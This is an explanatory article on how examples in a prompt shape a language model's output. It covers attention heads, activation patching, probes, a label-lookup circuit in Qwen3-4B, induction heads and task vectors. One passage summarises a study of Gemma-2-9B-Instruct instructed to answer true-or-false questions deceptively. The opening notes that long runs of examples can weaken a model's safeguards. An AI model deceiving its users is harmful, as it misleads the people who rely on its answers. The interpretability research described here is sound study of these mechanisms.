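# How examples in a prompt change a language model's outputs: explanations from its internal representations

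## In-context learning and how its internal causes are tested

In-context learning is a language model's performing a task that examples in its prompt specify, with no change to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). Each input-output example in the prompt is a demonstration. The final input, for which the model must supply the output, is the query. In the following prompt, four demonstrations pair short sentences with arbitrary labels, and a query follows:

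```
The train was clean and quiet -> foo
My phone broke after two days -> bar
It was the best concert of the year -> foo
The hotel room smelled of damp -> bar
The parcel arrived late ->
```

The expected continuation is *bar*, because the prompt labels complaints *bar* and compliments *foo*. The weights cannot have stored this answer, since both words are programmers' placeholders with no link to complaints outside this prompt. Swapping the two labels throughout changes the right answer to *foo*, even though the query sentence and the weights stay the same. The weights do contribute a good deal, including whatever lets the model tell a complaint from a compliment, but the model must get the pairing of class and label from the prompt while processing it.

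Understanding how in-context learning works has practical value because a prompt can change a model's behaviour after its developer has finished training and testing it. Developers also rely on in-context learning to direct models and to build agents from them. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) listed 18 open problems, the first of which was that in-context learning is a black box. They argued that it is hard to foresee how a prompt will alter a deployed model without knowing the mechanism, and that a prompt might bring out a dangerous capability that nobody had tested for. Long runs of examples can also weaken a model's safeguards.

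Anwar and colleagues judged the available techniques too limited to produce a general account soon, and recommended case studies that restrict the form of the prompt and the task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) is such a study, with prompts much like the one above. The preprint covers prompts with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations, mainly in three open models of three to four billion parameters. Anwar and colleagues left open whether such case studies add up to a general understanding, including of how different prompt styles affect the result.

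### From prompt to answer inside a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. This vector initially represents only the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Gao and Gao studied, has 36 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Any vector inside the network during a run, including the residual stream and the output of an attention head or MLP, is called an activation.

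An attention head chooses what to copy by matching vectors. From the residual stream at the current position it computes a query vector *q*, which is distinct from the query at the end of the prompt despite the shared name. From each position *j* up to the current one it computes a key vector *kⱼ* and a value vector *vⱼ*. The weight on position *j* is a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

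aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, and another matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. If a head's scores at the final arrow of the parcel prompt are 2 for each *bar* and 0 for each *foo*, then, ignoring all other positions, each *bar* receives a weight of about 0.44 and each *foo* about 0.06. The head therefore copies mostly from the *bar* positions. Different heads match on different things. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

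At the last position, the model converts the final residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a task with two labels, a convenient summary is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the alternative, in natural-log units called nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other. When Gao and Gao swapped the labels throughout their prompts, Qwen3-4B's margin for the original answer shifted by 7.18 nats on average.

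Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component raising both labels' logits equally does not affect the margin between them, and that a given contribution changes the margin by the same amount whatever other components have added. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. But the margin can improve merely because an intervention has lowered the wrong label's logit, so they advise checking each label's log-probability too. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different metrics and ways of altering the prompt could lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

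### Ablation, patching, steering and attribution

Suppose a model gives *bar* a margin of +2.0 nats on the parcel prompt. All the figures for that prompt are invented to show the arithmetic.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average. A researcher might replace one head's output at the final arrow with its mean over many similar prompts, then run the later layers as usual. If the margin falls by 0.6 nats, to +1.4, that drop is the head's measured effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the mean is a slightly more principled replacement than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network. Neither version shows why the head mattered. Its output may have carried the class of the query sentence, the fact that the text is in English, or the fact that a label comes after an arrow, and losing any of these could have lowered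 the margin by 0.6 nats.

Activation patching narrows the possibilities. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a prompt that differs in a single respect. Changing *late* to *early* in the parcel prompt makes *foo* the right answer and, if each word is one token, keeps the other tokens in the same positions. The researcher runs the *early* prompt, saves the head's output at the final arrow, then runs the *late* prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. Suppose the margin of *bar* over *foo* is −1.8 nats on the *early* prompt and +2.0 on the *late* prompt, and the patch lowers the *late* margin to +1.0. The head's output then accounts for 1.0 of the 3.8 nats that separate the prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a label, so neither fact can explain the shift.

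Activations can be patched in either direction. Putting an altered activation into a working run tests whether the original activation was necessary, while putting a working activation into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. A researcher who uses only one of these tests can miss heads that matter. If the model needs two heads together, restoring one alone may not restore the answer. If either head can supply the label by itself, altering one may change nothing. Such redundancy does occur. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when another head fails, and cite a measurement in which this compensation made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally contributes 1 nat would appear to contribute only 0.3.

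Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. For the parcel prompt, the researcher could take many pairs of complaints and compliments as queries, average the difference between their residual streams at the final arrow, and add that average while the model processes *late*. Suppose the margin drops from +2.0 to −0.6, so the model now outputs *foo*, while a random vector of the same length moves the margin by only 0.1. The vector's direction, not just its size, would then be responsible for the change. A large enough vector can push a network into states that no ordinary text produces, so Gao and Gao set the vector's size to match the difference that occurs in the model between paired prompts.

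The fourth method, direct logit attribution, involves no intervention. The final residual stream is a sum of the starting vector *e*, the head outputs *hᵢ* and the MLP outputs *mₗ*, so the margin between two single-token labels is a sum as well:

margin = (w·e + Σ w·hᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

The vector *w* is the direction in the residual stream that favours *bar* over *foo*, and *ρ* is the overall scale of the final vector, which the model divides by before computing logits. Projecting each component's output onto *w* gives that component's share. If the head from the ablation example has a share of +0.3, and its average output has a share of zero, about half of its 0.6-nat effect was direct and the rest passed through later components. A head with no direct share can still be necessary, because later heads depend on what it adds. Gao and Gao checked the formula prompt by prompt and found that the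 shares added up to the model's margin with a mean error below 0.05 nats in two models. This agreement confirms that the shares were calculated correctly, but it cannot confirm an explanation of in-context learning, because the sum holds for any transformer of this design, trained or not.

### Information that is present but unused

Before intervening on an activation, researchers often look for information in it by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activation vector. In the parcel prompt, a probe might accurately recover the query sentence's class at some layer, and other probes might recover the sentence's length or subject. These results don't show that later layers use any of those properties to choose between *foo* and *bar*.

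*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer's residual stream using only trials in which the model had output the wrong candidate. The probe still identified the correct answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent by chance, so the correct answer was decodable even when the model output something else. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects, where patching activations changed the count although probes recovered little count information from them. At the final layer, probes were accurate but patching no longer changed the count.

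In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model that they told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of recurring directions called features, to compare the features that a truth probe weights most heavily with those to which the model's answer is most sensitive. The two lists shared only about 12 per cent of their members. Ablating the shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many the team removed. Ablating features that only the probe weighted flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter check, in which the team chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.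 There, the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent. Since the probe-only features also had some effect, the safer conclusion from this preprint is that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what drives the output.

Without a suitable control, an intervention can also appear to confirm an explanation that it does not support. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five of them reduced performance by 1.875 nats. For the leading head, restoring its original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage, and probes could read task information from the selected heads. These results suggested that the leading head carries the requested operation. Quirke then tested this by moving the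 head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. A control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338 nats. The first patch had evidently transferred the general context of its source prompt, with no sign of addition in particular.

Quirke does not rule out a portable representation of the operation. The same kind of intervention succeeded with a function vector (the summed output of a few heads, which can make a model perform a task) when the prompt did not specify a task, but failed when the prompt named an opposing task.

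### Matched controls and fresh prompts

The most important controls are those that could have shown the claim to be false. For the parcel prompt, one such control would replace a complaint among the demonstrations with a different complaint of the same length, which should not change the answer. Gao and Gao ran this check in Qwen3-4B. Same-class replacements changed the margin by 0.08 nats on average, compared with 2.87 nats for replacements from the other class, so the effect depended on the class rather than the wording.

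Researchers who ablate a group of heads need to compare it with random groups from the same layers, because removing any twenty heads may do some harm. They also need to test the group on new prompts. Qwen3-4B has more than a thousand heads, so if a researcher ablates them one at a time and keeps the twenty with the largest effects, some will have ranked highly only by chance on those prompts. Gao and Gao chose twenty heads on one set of prompts and ablated them together on a new set. The margin fell by 0.74 nats, whereas ablating twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. They also tested six heads that appeared to move information about each sentence's class to its label, but ablating these had no more effect than ablating six random heads.

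Some experiments could not have failed. Gao and Gao patched the keys and values at every label token, in every layer, from a prompt with the labels exchanged, and recovered the full 7.18-nat shift. They acknowledge that the same patch would work perfectly in a transformer with random weights. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so replacing everything that other positions receive from those tokens is equivalent to running the other prompt. Only patches that can fail, such as those limited to some layers or to values without keys, give informative results.

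Testing on new prompts from the same source reduces the risk that a result depends on a lucky selection of prompts, but it does not show that the result holds for prompts from other sources. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result is specific to the kind of prompt used to obtain it, and models are known to be sensitive to the format and order of demonstrations. Model size is another limitation, since the models studied by Gao and Gao, Quirke, and Tiwari and colleagues have at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than the most widely used systems.

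### Three tests for an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and describe its aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour by studying internal computation. They think it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural testing misses, and they point to calls for claims that other researchers can falsify and reproduce. Meeting those demands for in-context learning means answering three questions.

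Altering a model's internals can test whether an explanation identifies causes. If the explanation is that certain attention heads retrieve the label for the parcel sentence, then altering those heads should move the margin in the direction the explanation implies, and by more than altering matched controls does. This should hold on prompts that weren't used to choose the heads.

An explanation of in-context learning should predict the model's behavior on unseen prompts. Someone with the explanation and the relevant internal measurements should be able to say in advance which new prompts the model will get wrong, or how far the margin will move after a fifth demonstration. A formula fails this test if it fits only the prompts used to set its constants.

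A targeted intervention should be able to make the model output *foo* for complaints without affecting its English or its handling of other tasks. If the answer changes because the model has stopped working properly, the intervention fails.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A probe may predict a model's errors from information that does not contribute to them. An edit may change the output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use, a possibility Quirke takes from earlier work on patching. The researcher can then control the answer without knowing how the model normally reaches it.

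## How models look up answers in the examples

A model can get an answer from its prompt by finding an earlier case that resembles the current one and copying what followed it. Induction heads do this for exact repetitions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. The evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for larger ones. Later studies of labelled examples found circuits that also match and copy, but they match the class of a sentence instead of an exact token.

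### Copying a repeated pattern

Suppose that *violin* follows *copper* in a string of random words, and *copper* then appears again:

```
position   1        2        3       4       5
token      copper   violin   apple   seven   copper
```

An induction head makes *violin* more likely as the next token. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. At position 2, the previous-token head adds information about *copper* to the residual stream, which then represents both the token at that position and the token before it. At position 3, it adds information about *violin*, and so on.

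The induction head acts in a later layer. At position 5, its query vector represents the current token, *copper*. Each key vector represents the token *before* its position, so the key at position 2 also represents *copper*, and the head attends mostly to that position. The value vector at position 2 represents the token there, *violin*. The head copies this value into the residual stream at position 5, which raises the logit of *violin*.

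A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because an attention score depends only on the residual streams at the two positions involved. Without an earlier head, the residual stream at position 2 contains no information about the token at position 1.

The same procedure works whatever the two tokens are. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model could not have memorised. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise its probability as the next token.

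### Evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This improvement grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

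Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the team also changed the architecture to let each key blend information from the current token and the previous one. This change removes the need for a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier than they had without the change.

The strongest evidence came from ablating heads in small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, induction heads also contributed, but Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence only suggestive about whether they account for most in-context learning. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They acknowledged that other circuits combining heads from different layers might form at the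 same time as induction heads and contribute more in large models.

Their measure also captured more than the ability to perform a task from demonstrations. Even when the prompt demonstrates no task, a model can predict the 500th token of a novel better than the 50th because it has already seen the characters' names. Their closest test to labelled demonstrations involved one head in the 13-billion-parameter model. Each line of the prompt followed one of four templates, such as a month and an animal, and ended with a number identifying the template. From the colon before the number, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct earlier positions. For *January bird*, it attended mainly to *April fish*, even though *grey bird* shared a word with *January bird*. The same head also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens, so it is plausible that induction heads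 can match categories, but attention patterns do not show how much this head contributed to the model's answers.

### Information collected at label tokens

An induction head that matches only exact tokens cannot solve the parcel prompt. The prompt ends with an arrow and contains four earlier arrows, two before *foo* and two before *bar*, so copying equally from all four would favour neither label. To choose correctly, the model must match the query with demonstrations of the same class, so information about each sentence has to reach the label that follows it.

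Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found signs of this transfer in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used four text-classification tasks, usually with one demonstration per class. Preventing the label words from attending to any earlier text had a large effect on the models' answers when done in the first five layers, but almost none when done in the last five. Doing the same to random non-label words also had little effect. In later layers, the attention from the final position to each label word predicted well which label the model would output, although this correlation alone does not show that the attention caused the output.

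Wang and colleagues then removed the demonstrations and kept only the activations the model had computed at the label words and at formatting words such as *Review:*. GPT-J's average accuracy was 55.6 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent with the full demonstrations. They also tried 20 random selections of other words in place of the label words. The selection that best preserved GPT-J's original answers gave an accuracy of 52.3 per cent, so accuracy was only a weak test of whether label words are special. Agreement with the model's original answers was clearer evidence, at 89 per cent with the label words and 71 per cent with the best random selection.

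Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed a more detailed sequence after studying Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On their account, a model first summarises each sentence at the token just before its label, which in the parcel prompt is the arrow. Attention heads then copy this summary into the label token. At the query's arrow, other heads attend to label tokens whose stored summaries resemble the query and copy their labels. More than half of the heads that attended strongly to label tokens did not favour the correct ones, so only a minority had access to the relevant similarity.

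Cho and colleagues tested this sequence in Llama 3 8B by cutting the attention connections for each step. The model's accuracy was 68.6 per cent with four demonstrations and 50.7 per cent with none. Cutting the connections from the label tokens to the query's final token lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, whereas cutting an equal number of unrelated connections lowered it by about 0.1. The loss should have been 17.9 points if the demonstrations' entire benefit had passed through those connections. Cutting the connections that copy each summary into its label token lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. These results leave considerable room for other routes, several of which Cho and colleagues identified, although they called their own circuit dominant.

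*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) also found that collecting information from label tokens explains only part of Gemma-2 2B's performance, and that the additional connections the model needs vary by task.

### The parcel prompt in Qwen3-4B

Gao and Gao describe a circuit in which each label token works like an entry in a lookup table. The key is the class of the preceding sentence, and the value is the label. They identified the circuit's stages on many prompts of the same form as the parcel prompt, so that prompt can illustrate how the stages fit together in Qwen3-4B. They number the model's layers from 0 to 35.

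In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same token. For example, at the second *foo* they attend to the first. They then add a signal to the residual stream that marks the label as repeated.

In layers 10 to 23, about twenty *writer heads* attend from each label token to the words of the sentence it labels. At the first *foo*, they attend to "The train was clean and quiet" and add a vector that represents a compliment, while at the first *bar* they add one that represents a complaint. The same direction distinguishes the two classes whichever label follows the sentence.

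The model then processes the query, "The parcel arrived late". At the final arrow, heads in layers 20 to 23 collect the repeat signal from the label tokens. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 add a representation of the query's class, which Gao and Gao call the *query code*. About ninety *reader heads* in the upper layers compare this code with the classes stored at the label tokens. They attend more to the two occurrences of *bar*, because both follow complaints, and copy that label's identity to the final arrow. Later heads and MLPs use much of this information to raise the logit for *bar*. About two dozen other heads make the most recent label less likely.

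The reader heads work in the same basic way as the induction head in the *copper violin* example. Both attend to a position because of what came before it and copy what is at that position. For the reader heads, though, the match depends on the class of a whole sentence.

### Separating the class from the label

If this account is correct, swapping the labels should change the readers' values, and changing a sentence should change their keys. Gao and Gao tested this by patching keys and values separately for the eight readers that most clearly distinguished matching labels. The table shows the effects on the margin for the original answer, in nats.

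| Change to the prompt | Effect of the whole change | Effect of patching the eight readers' keys | Effect of patching their values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swap *foo* and *bar* throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with a sentence of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

With values patched in from the prompt with swapped labels, the readers still attended to the same positions but copied the opposite label, and the margin fell by 2.16 nats. Patching in the keys from that prompt raised the margin slightly. In the sentence swap, patching the readers' values had little effect, but patching their keys lowered the margin because one label now followed a sentence of the wrong class.

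Eight readers account for only part of the effect of either the label swap or the sentence swap. Gao and Gao recovered 86 per cent of the label swap's effect by patching the values at the label tokens in all of layers 21 to 29. Qwen3-4B's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in those layers carried about half of the effect. For the sentence swap, patches at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats.

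Wang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues had shown that label tokens collect information and pass it on. Gao and Gao's main advance was to show that the class of the sentence determines where the readers attend, while the identity of the label determines what they copy.

The accounts differ on how the class reaches the label. Cho and colleagues describe a transfer through the token just before the label, whereas the writer heads that Gao and Gao describe attend directly to the words of the sentence. A direct route could explain why cutting the connection from the token before the label lowered Llama 3 8B's score by only 3.4 points. However, the two teams used different models and different kinds of labels, and neither tested this explanation.

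Gao and Gao also tested the query's side of the match by replacing the query with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin for the original answer by 1.33 nats. Patching only the outputs of the two query-code heads accounted for 0.53 nats of that change, while patching random pairs of heads accounted for less than 0.05. The query code was almost unrelated to the class vector at the label tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment). The readers can still compare the two because each head applies different weights to the query's position and the label tokens. About 64 per cent of the query code's squared length lay in directions that affect the readers' matching, compared with 4 per cent for a random set of directions of the same size.

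The lookup can work only if the model represents the relevant class. When the classes depended on word parity or the third letter of a word, Gao and Gao could not find a linear representation of the class at the arrow, and the model did not learn the labels however many demonstrations they supplied. When they added a class vector by hand to the query and to the label tokens of the query's class in such prompts, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. This suggests that the later stages could use the class information once it was present, although they had to know the right class to supply it.

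### The signal that a label has repeated

Qwen3-4B gave the correct label about 20 per cent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. But it could retrieve a label that appeared only once if other labels in the prompt repeated. Gao and Gao inferred that something about the prompt as a whole enables the model to look up labels.

Gao and Gao found a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow that separated prompts with repeated labels from otherwise similar prompts without them. The average projection onto this direction was +18.3 for prompts with repeated labels and about −21 for those without. Ablating the sixteen heads that detect repeated tokens lowered the first average to −0.3, while ablating sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The detectors therefore account for about half of the difference, and Gao and Gao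 do not know what accounts for the rest.

The repeat signal affects where the readers attend. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. These readers put much of their unused attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. When Gao and Gao added the repeat signal to prompts without repeated labels, the first token's attention score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels' score in the three readers they examined most closely. A drop of 3.65 nats cuts the ratio of attention on the first token to attention on a matching label by a factor of about 38. Adding random directions of the same length changed this relative score by at most 0.2 nats.

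Another experiment tested whether this change in attention accounts for the signal's effect on the answer. Gao and Gao disabled the repeat detectors and added the signal by hand to prompts without repeated labels, which raised the margin 0.58 nats above its normal level. When they removed the signal only from the input to twenty readers' query vectors, the gain fell to 0.43 nats. They estimate that a quarter to a third of the signal's effect passes through those queries, and they have not identified how the rest reaches the answer.

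Gao and Gao trained transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch on an artificial version of the labelling task. The models developed no repeat signal when the demonstrations always determined the correct answer. In another set of runs, the answer was unpredictable whenever the labels did not repeat. Four of the five models learned this task, and all four developed a repeat signal. Pretrained models may have developed the signal for a similar reason, having learned that an unrepeated pairing is often not worth copying, but the experiment does not show this.

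### Why no single reader is necessary

The twenty heads that, when ablated together, reduced the margin by 0.74 nats were all readers. Ablating the most important reader alone lowered it by only 0.09 nats.

Part of the reason is that each head makes only a small direct contribution to the answer. A reader's contribution depends on how much attention it pays to the matching labels and how strongly its output weights turn the difference between labels into a difference between logits. No head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats would require at least seven heads. In practice, when the query changed class, it took 14 heads to account for half of the direct change in the margin and 46 to account for 80 per cent.

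Individual readers have some information about the right answer. Each one typically attends more to labels of the matching class, though this preference is weak compared with the variation between individual label tokens. Using prompts with rare-word labels such as *zorp* and *quil*, Gao and Gao tested whether a few amplified readers could replace the others, as they should if limited output strength were the only problem. Ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four still left the margin 0.46 nats below normal, and a larger multiplier lowered it further. The ablated readers must therefore have supplied something that the other three lacked.

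Another prediction received only weak support. Gao and Gao expected that ablating the seven largest direct contributors in the last six layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured loss was 0.16 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. They did not test whether a particular reader becomes necessary after others have been removed. Their results show that removing any one reader from the intact model has little effect, but it is unclear why training spread the work across so many readers.

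### Running the model with only the named heads

If an explanation names the right components, they should still work when the other components cannot contribute. Gao and Gao tested this property, called faithfulness, at the final position by keeping the named heads and the late MLPs and replacing the output of every other head. They left all earlier positions intact, so the full model still prepared the label tokens. The test therefore covers the lookup from those tokens but cannot show that the named writer heads are sufficient to prepare them.

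The table below shows the margins after each removed head's output was replaced with its output from another prompt with the same pair of labels. The figures for partial models are calculated from the differences Gao and Gao report. Their symbol labels include *foo* and *bar*.

| Heads kept at the final position | Margin with rare-word labels | Margin with symbol labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| All heads | 1.14 | 0.55 |
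| First named set, 79 heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Final named set, 189 heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60 per cent of the original margin, but the exact share depends on the labels and on the replacement. In the table, it was 59 per cent for rare words and 49 per cent for symbols. When they used average outputs from matching prompts, it was 77 per cent for rare words and 60 per cent for symbols. In every case, the named heads did much better than random ones.

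The researchers later screened prompts with meaningful label words and added 110 heads. The resulting set of 189, about a sixth of the model's heads, produced a larger margin than the full model because the removed heads had, on balance, reduced the model's preference for the correct answer. The named heads are sufficient to carry out the lookup at the final position, but they do not reproduce the model's usual confidence. With symbol labels, the larger set overshot the full model's margin by more than the first set had undershot it.

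The choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion. When Gao and Gao used average outputs from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. Those averages were so far from the heads' usual outputs on these prompts that the later layers stopped working normally. In an early version of the test, the replacement for each prompt came from the same sentences under another pair of labels, so it still carried information about the correct class. On symbol labels, the 79-head set was 0.49 nats above the full model in that version, but 0.28 nats below it after the researchers corrected the problem.

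### Replication in other models

Gao and Gao repeated many of their experiments in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They counted a result as replicated if the same intervention had a detectable effect in the same direction and the matched control did not. They did not require the effects to be the same size.

Patching experiments in three models supported the readers' role. The researchers replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs from prompts in which the correct class was reversed. With rare-word labels, this produced about 60 per cent of the full change in Qwen3-4B, 45 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B, and slightly more than the full change in SmolLM3-3B. No single head had a large effect in Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B. Ablating twenty of Llama-3.2-3B's readers together lowered the margin by 0.56 nats with twelve demonstrations, but had no detectable effect with six.

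Gao and Gao also report that the separation between the class and the label holds in all three models. The evidence for the class is weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, where changing a sentence moved the margin by only 0.23 nats. Their figures for that model come from patching keys and values together, so they show which layers matter but do not separate the effect of the keys from that of the values.

Other connections differed between models or did not replicate. In Qwen3-4B, two heads carry 40 per cent of the effect of the query's class, but in the other models this effect is spread over many heads. Later attention heads and MLPs process much of the readers' output in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, but Llama-3.2-3B showed no sign of this intermediate step.

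The largest failure concerned the heads that detect repeated labels. Ablating them shifted the repeat signal in the expected direction in all three models. But in SmolLM3-3B, ablating them also raised the margin by 0.90 nats, and Gao and Gao conclude that they have connected these heads to the model's answers only in Qwen3-4B. The signal also appears to matter less in Llama-3.2-3B, which output a label on 67 per cent of prompts in which no label repeated, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen3-4B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that scored highest on a standard test for induction heads suppressed the lookup, and ablating them raised the margin by about 1 nat. A head's ability to repeat random sequences therefore does not reliably predict its role in labelling.

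Gao and Gao found readers and a repeat signal in Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest reader's share of the margin fell from 22 to 15 per cent as the models got larger. Gao and Gao also transferred the 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B to its instruction-tuned version. With symbol and rare-word labels, those heads alone kept the margin at or above its normal level.

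### When the lookup appears in training

Class-based lookup seems to develop much later than exact copying. Gao and Gao tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which are versions of the model saved during training. The model could already copy repeated labels at the earliest checkpoint, after 42 billion training tokens. It learned to match labels by class later, by 630 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter version had not learned to do this even after 4 trillion tokens.

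By comparison, the abrupt change Olsson and colleagues observed ended after about 5 billion tokens. The models and tests differ, and Gao and Gao used only thirty prompts at each checkpoint, so the timings are approximate. Even so, the gap suggests that forming induction heads is not enough to give a model this kind of in-context learning.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo's Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab observed a similar progression in a small transformer with two attention layers. The model first ignored the examples and relied on its weights, then attended to the labels in the prompt, and finally used the complete examples. Its accuracy levelled off at each stage before improving again.

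### Evidence from other tasks

Gao and Gao's study is a recent preprint, and they ran both the original experiments and the replications themselves. Results on such a narrow task do not establish that models use the same circuit to follow instructions or learn longer tasks from examples.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel examined abstract rules that apply to arbitrary tokens. She traced a circuit in three model families that represents the tokens abstractly, applies an induction step to those representations, and then retrieves the specific token. Patching activations from the induction stage of one prompt into another worked even when the prompts had no tokens in common. This supports the idea that models can apply an induction-like procedure to relations as well as to exact words.

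de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, studied image classification in Ministral 3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained nine images from three classes, paired with the arbitrary labels *Rud*, *Baz* and *Gip*, and a tenth image to classify. At the colon before each label, comparing the full residual streams revealed almost nothing about which images belonged together. The team then trained a projection to find the directions that best separated the classes. About ten dimensions were enough to classify the query with 90 per cent accuracy across ten datasets.

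To check whether the model uses these directions, de Senneville and colleagues removed the fifteen most important ones. The model's own accuracy fell from 82.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing 128 random dimensions lowered it by 1.9 percentage points. Doubling the fifteen dimensions raised accuracy by 3.9 points. The model evidently uses this small part of its residual stream to compare images, but does not rely on it entirely, since accuracy without it was still well above the 33 per cent expected by chance.

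## How models represent the demonstrated task

A model can copy an answer only if the answer is already in the prompt. In the parcel prompt, *bar* appears twice before the model has to output it. Many tasks that models pick up from demonstrations offer nothing to copy:

```
hot -> cold
early -> late
full -> empty
happy ->
```

The expected continuation is *sad*, which does not appear in the prompt. The model has to infer from the demonstrations that it should output opposites, then use its weights to find the opposite of *happy*. In 2023, two teams independently showed that a single vector can largely replace the demonstrations on tasks like this. One team took its vector from the residual stream, and the other summed the outputs of a few attention heads.

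### A task vector from the residual stream

A task vector is a residual-stream activation that a researcher takes after the demonstrations and uses to reproduce the task in another prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used such vectors to test whether in-context learning divides into two steps. On their hypothesis, a model's earlier layers condense the demonstrations *S* into a vector θ, and its later layers apply θ to the query *x*:

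θ = A(S), output = f(x, θ)

Attention lets every layer read both the demonstrations and the query, so a model need not first compress the demonstrations into a task representation θ and then apply θ to the query. If it does, θ should not depend on the query, and the later layers should not need the demonstrations.

The team's procedure meets both conditions. For the antonym prompt, they replace *happy* with a dummy query such as *tall*, run the model, and save the residual stream at the final arrow after some layer L. They then run the model on *happy ->* alone and overwrite the residual stream at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved vector. This vector cannot contain *sad*, because the model computed it without seeing *happy*. Overwriting also removes any information about *happy* already stored at the arrow, so the later layers must read that word from its own position.

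Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose the layer L using separate examples, and an intermediate layer worked best. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with the query alone.

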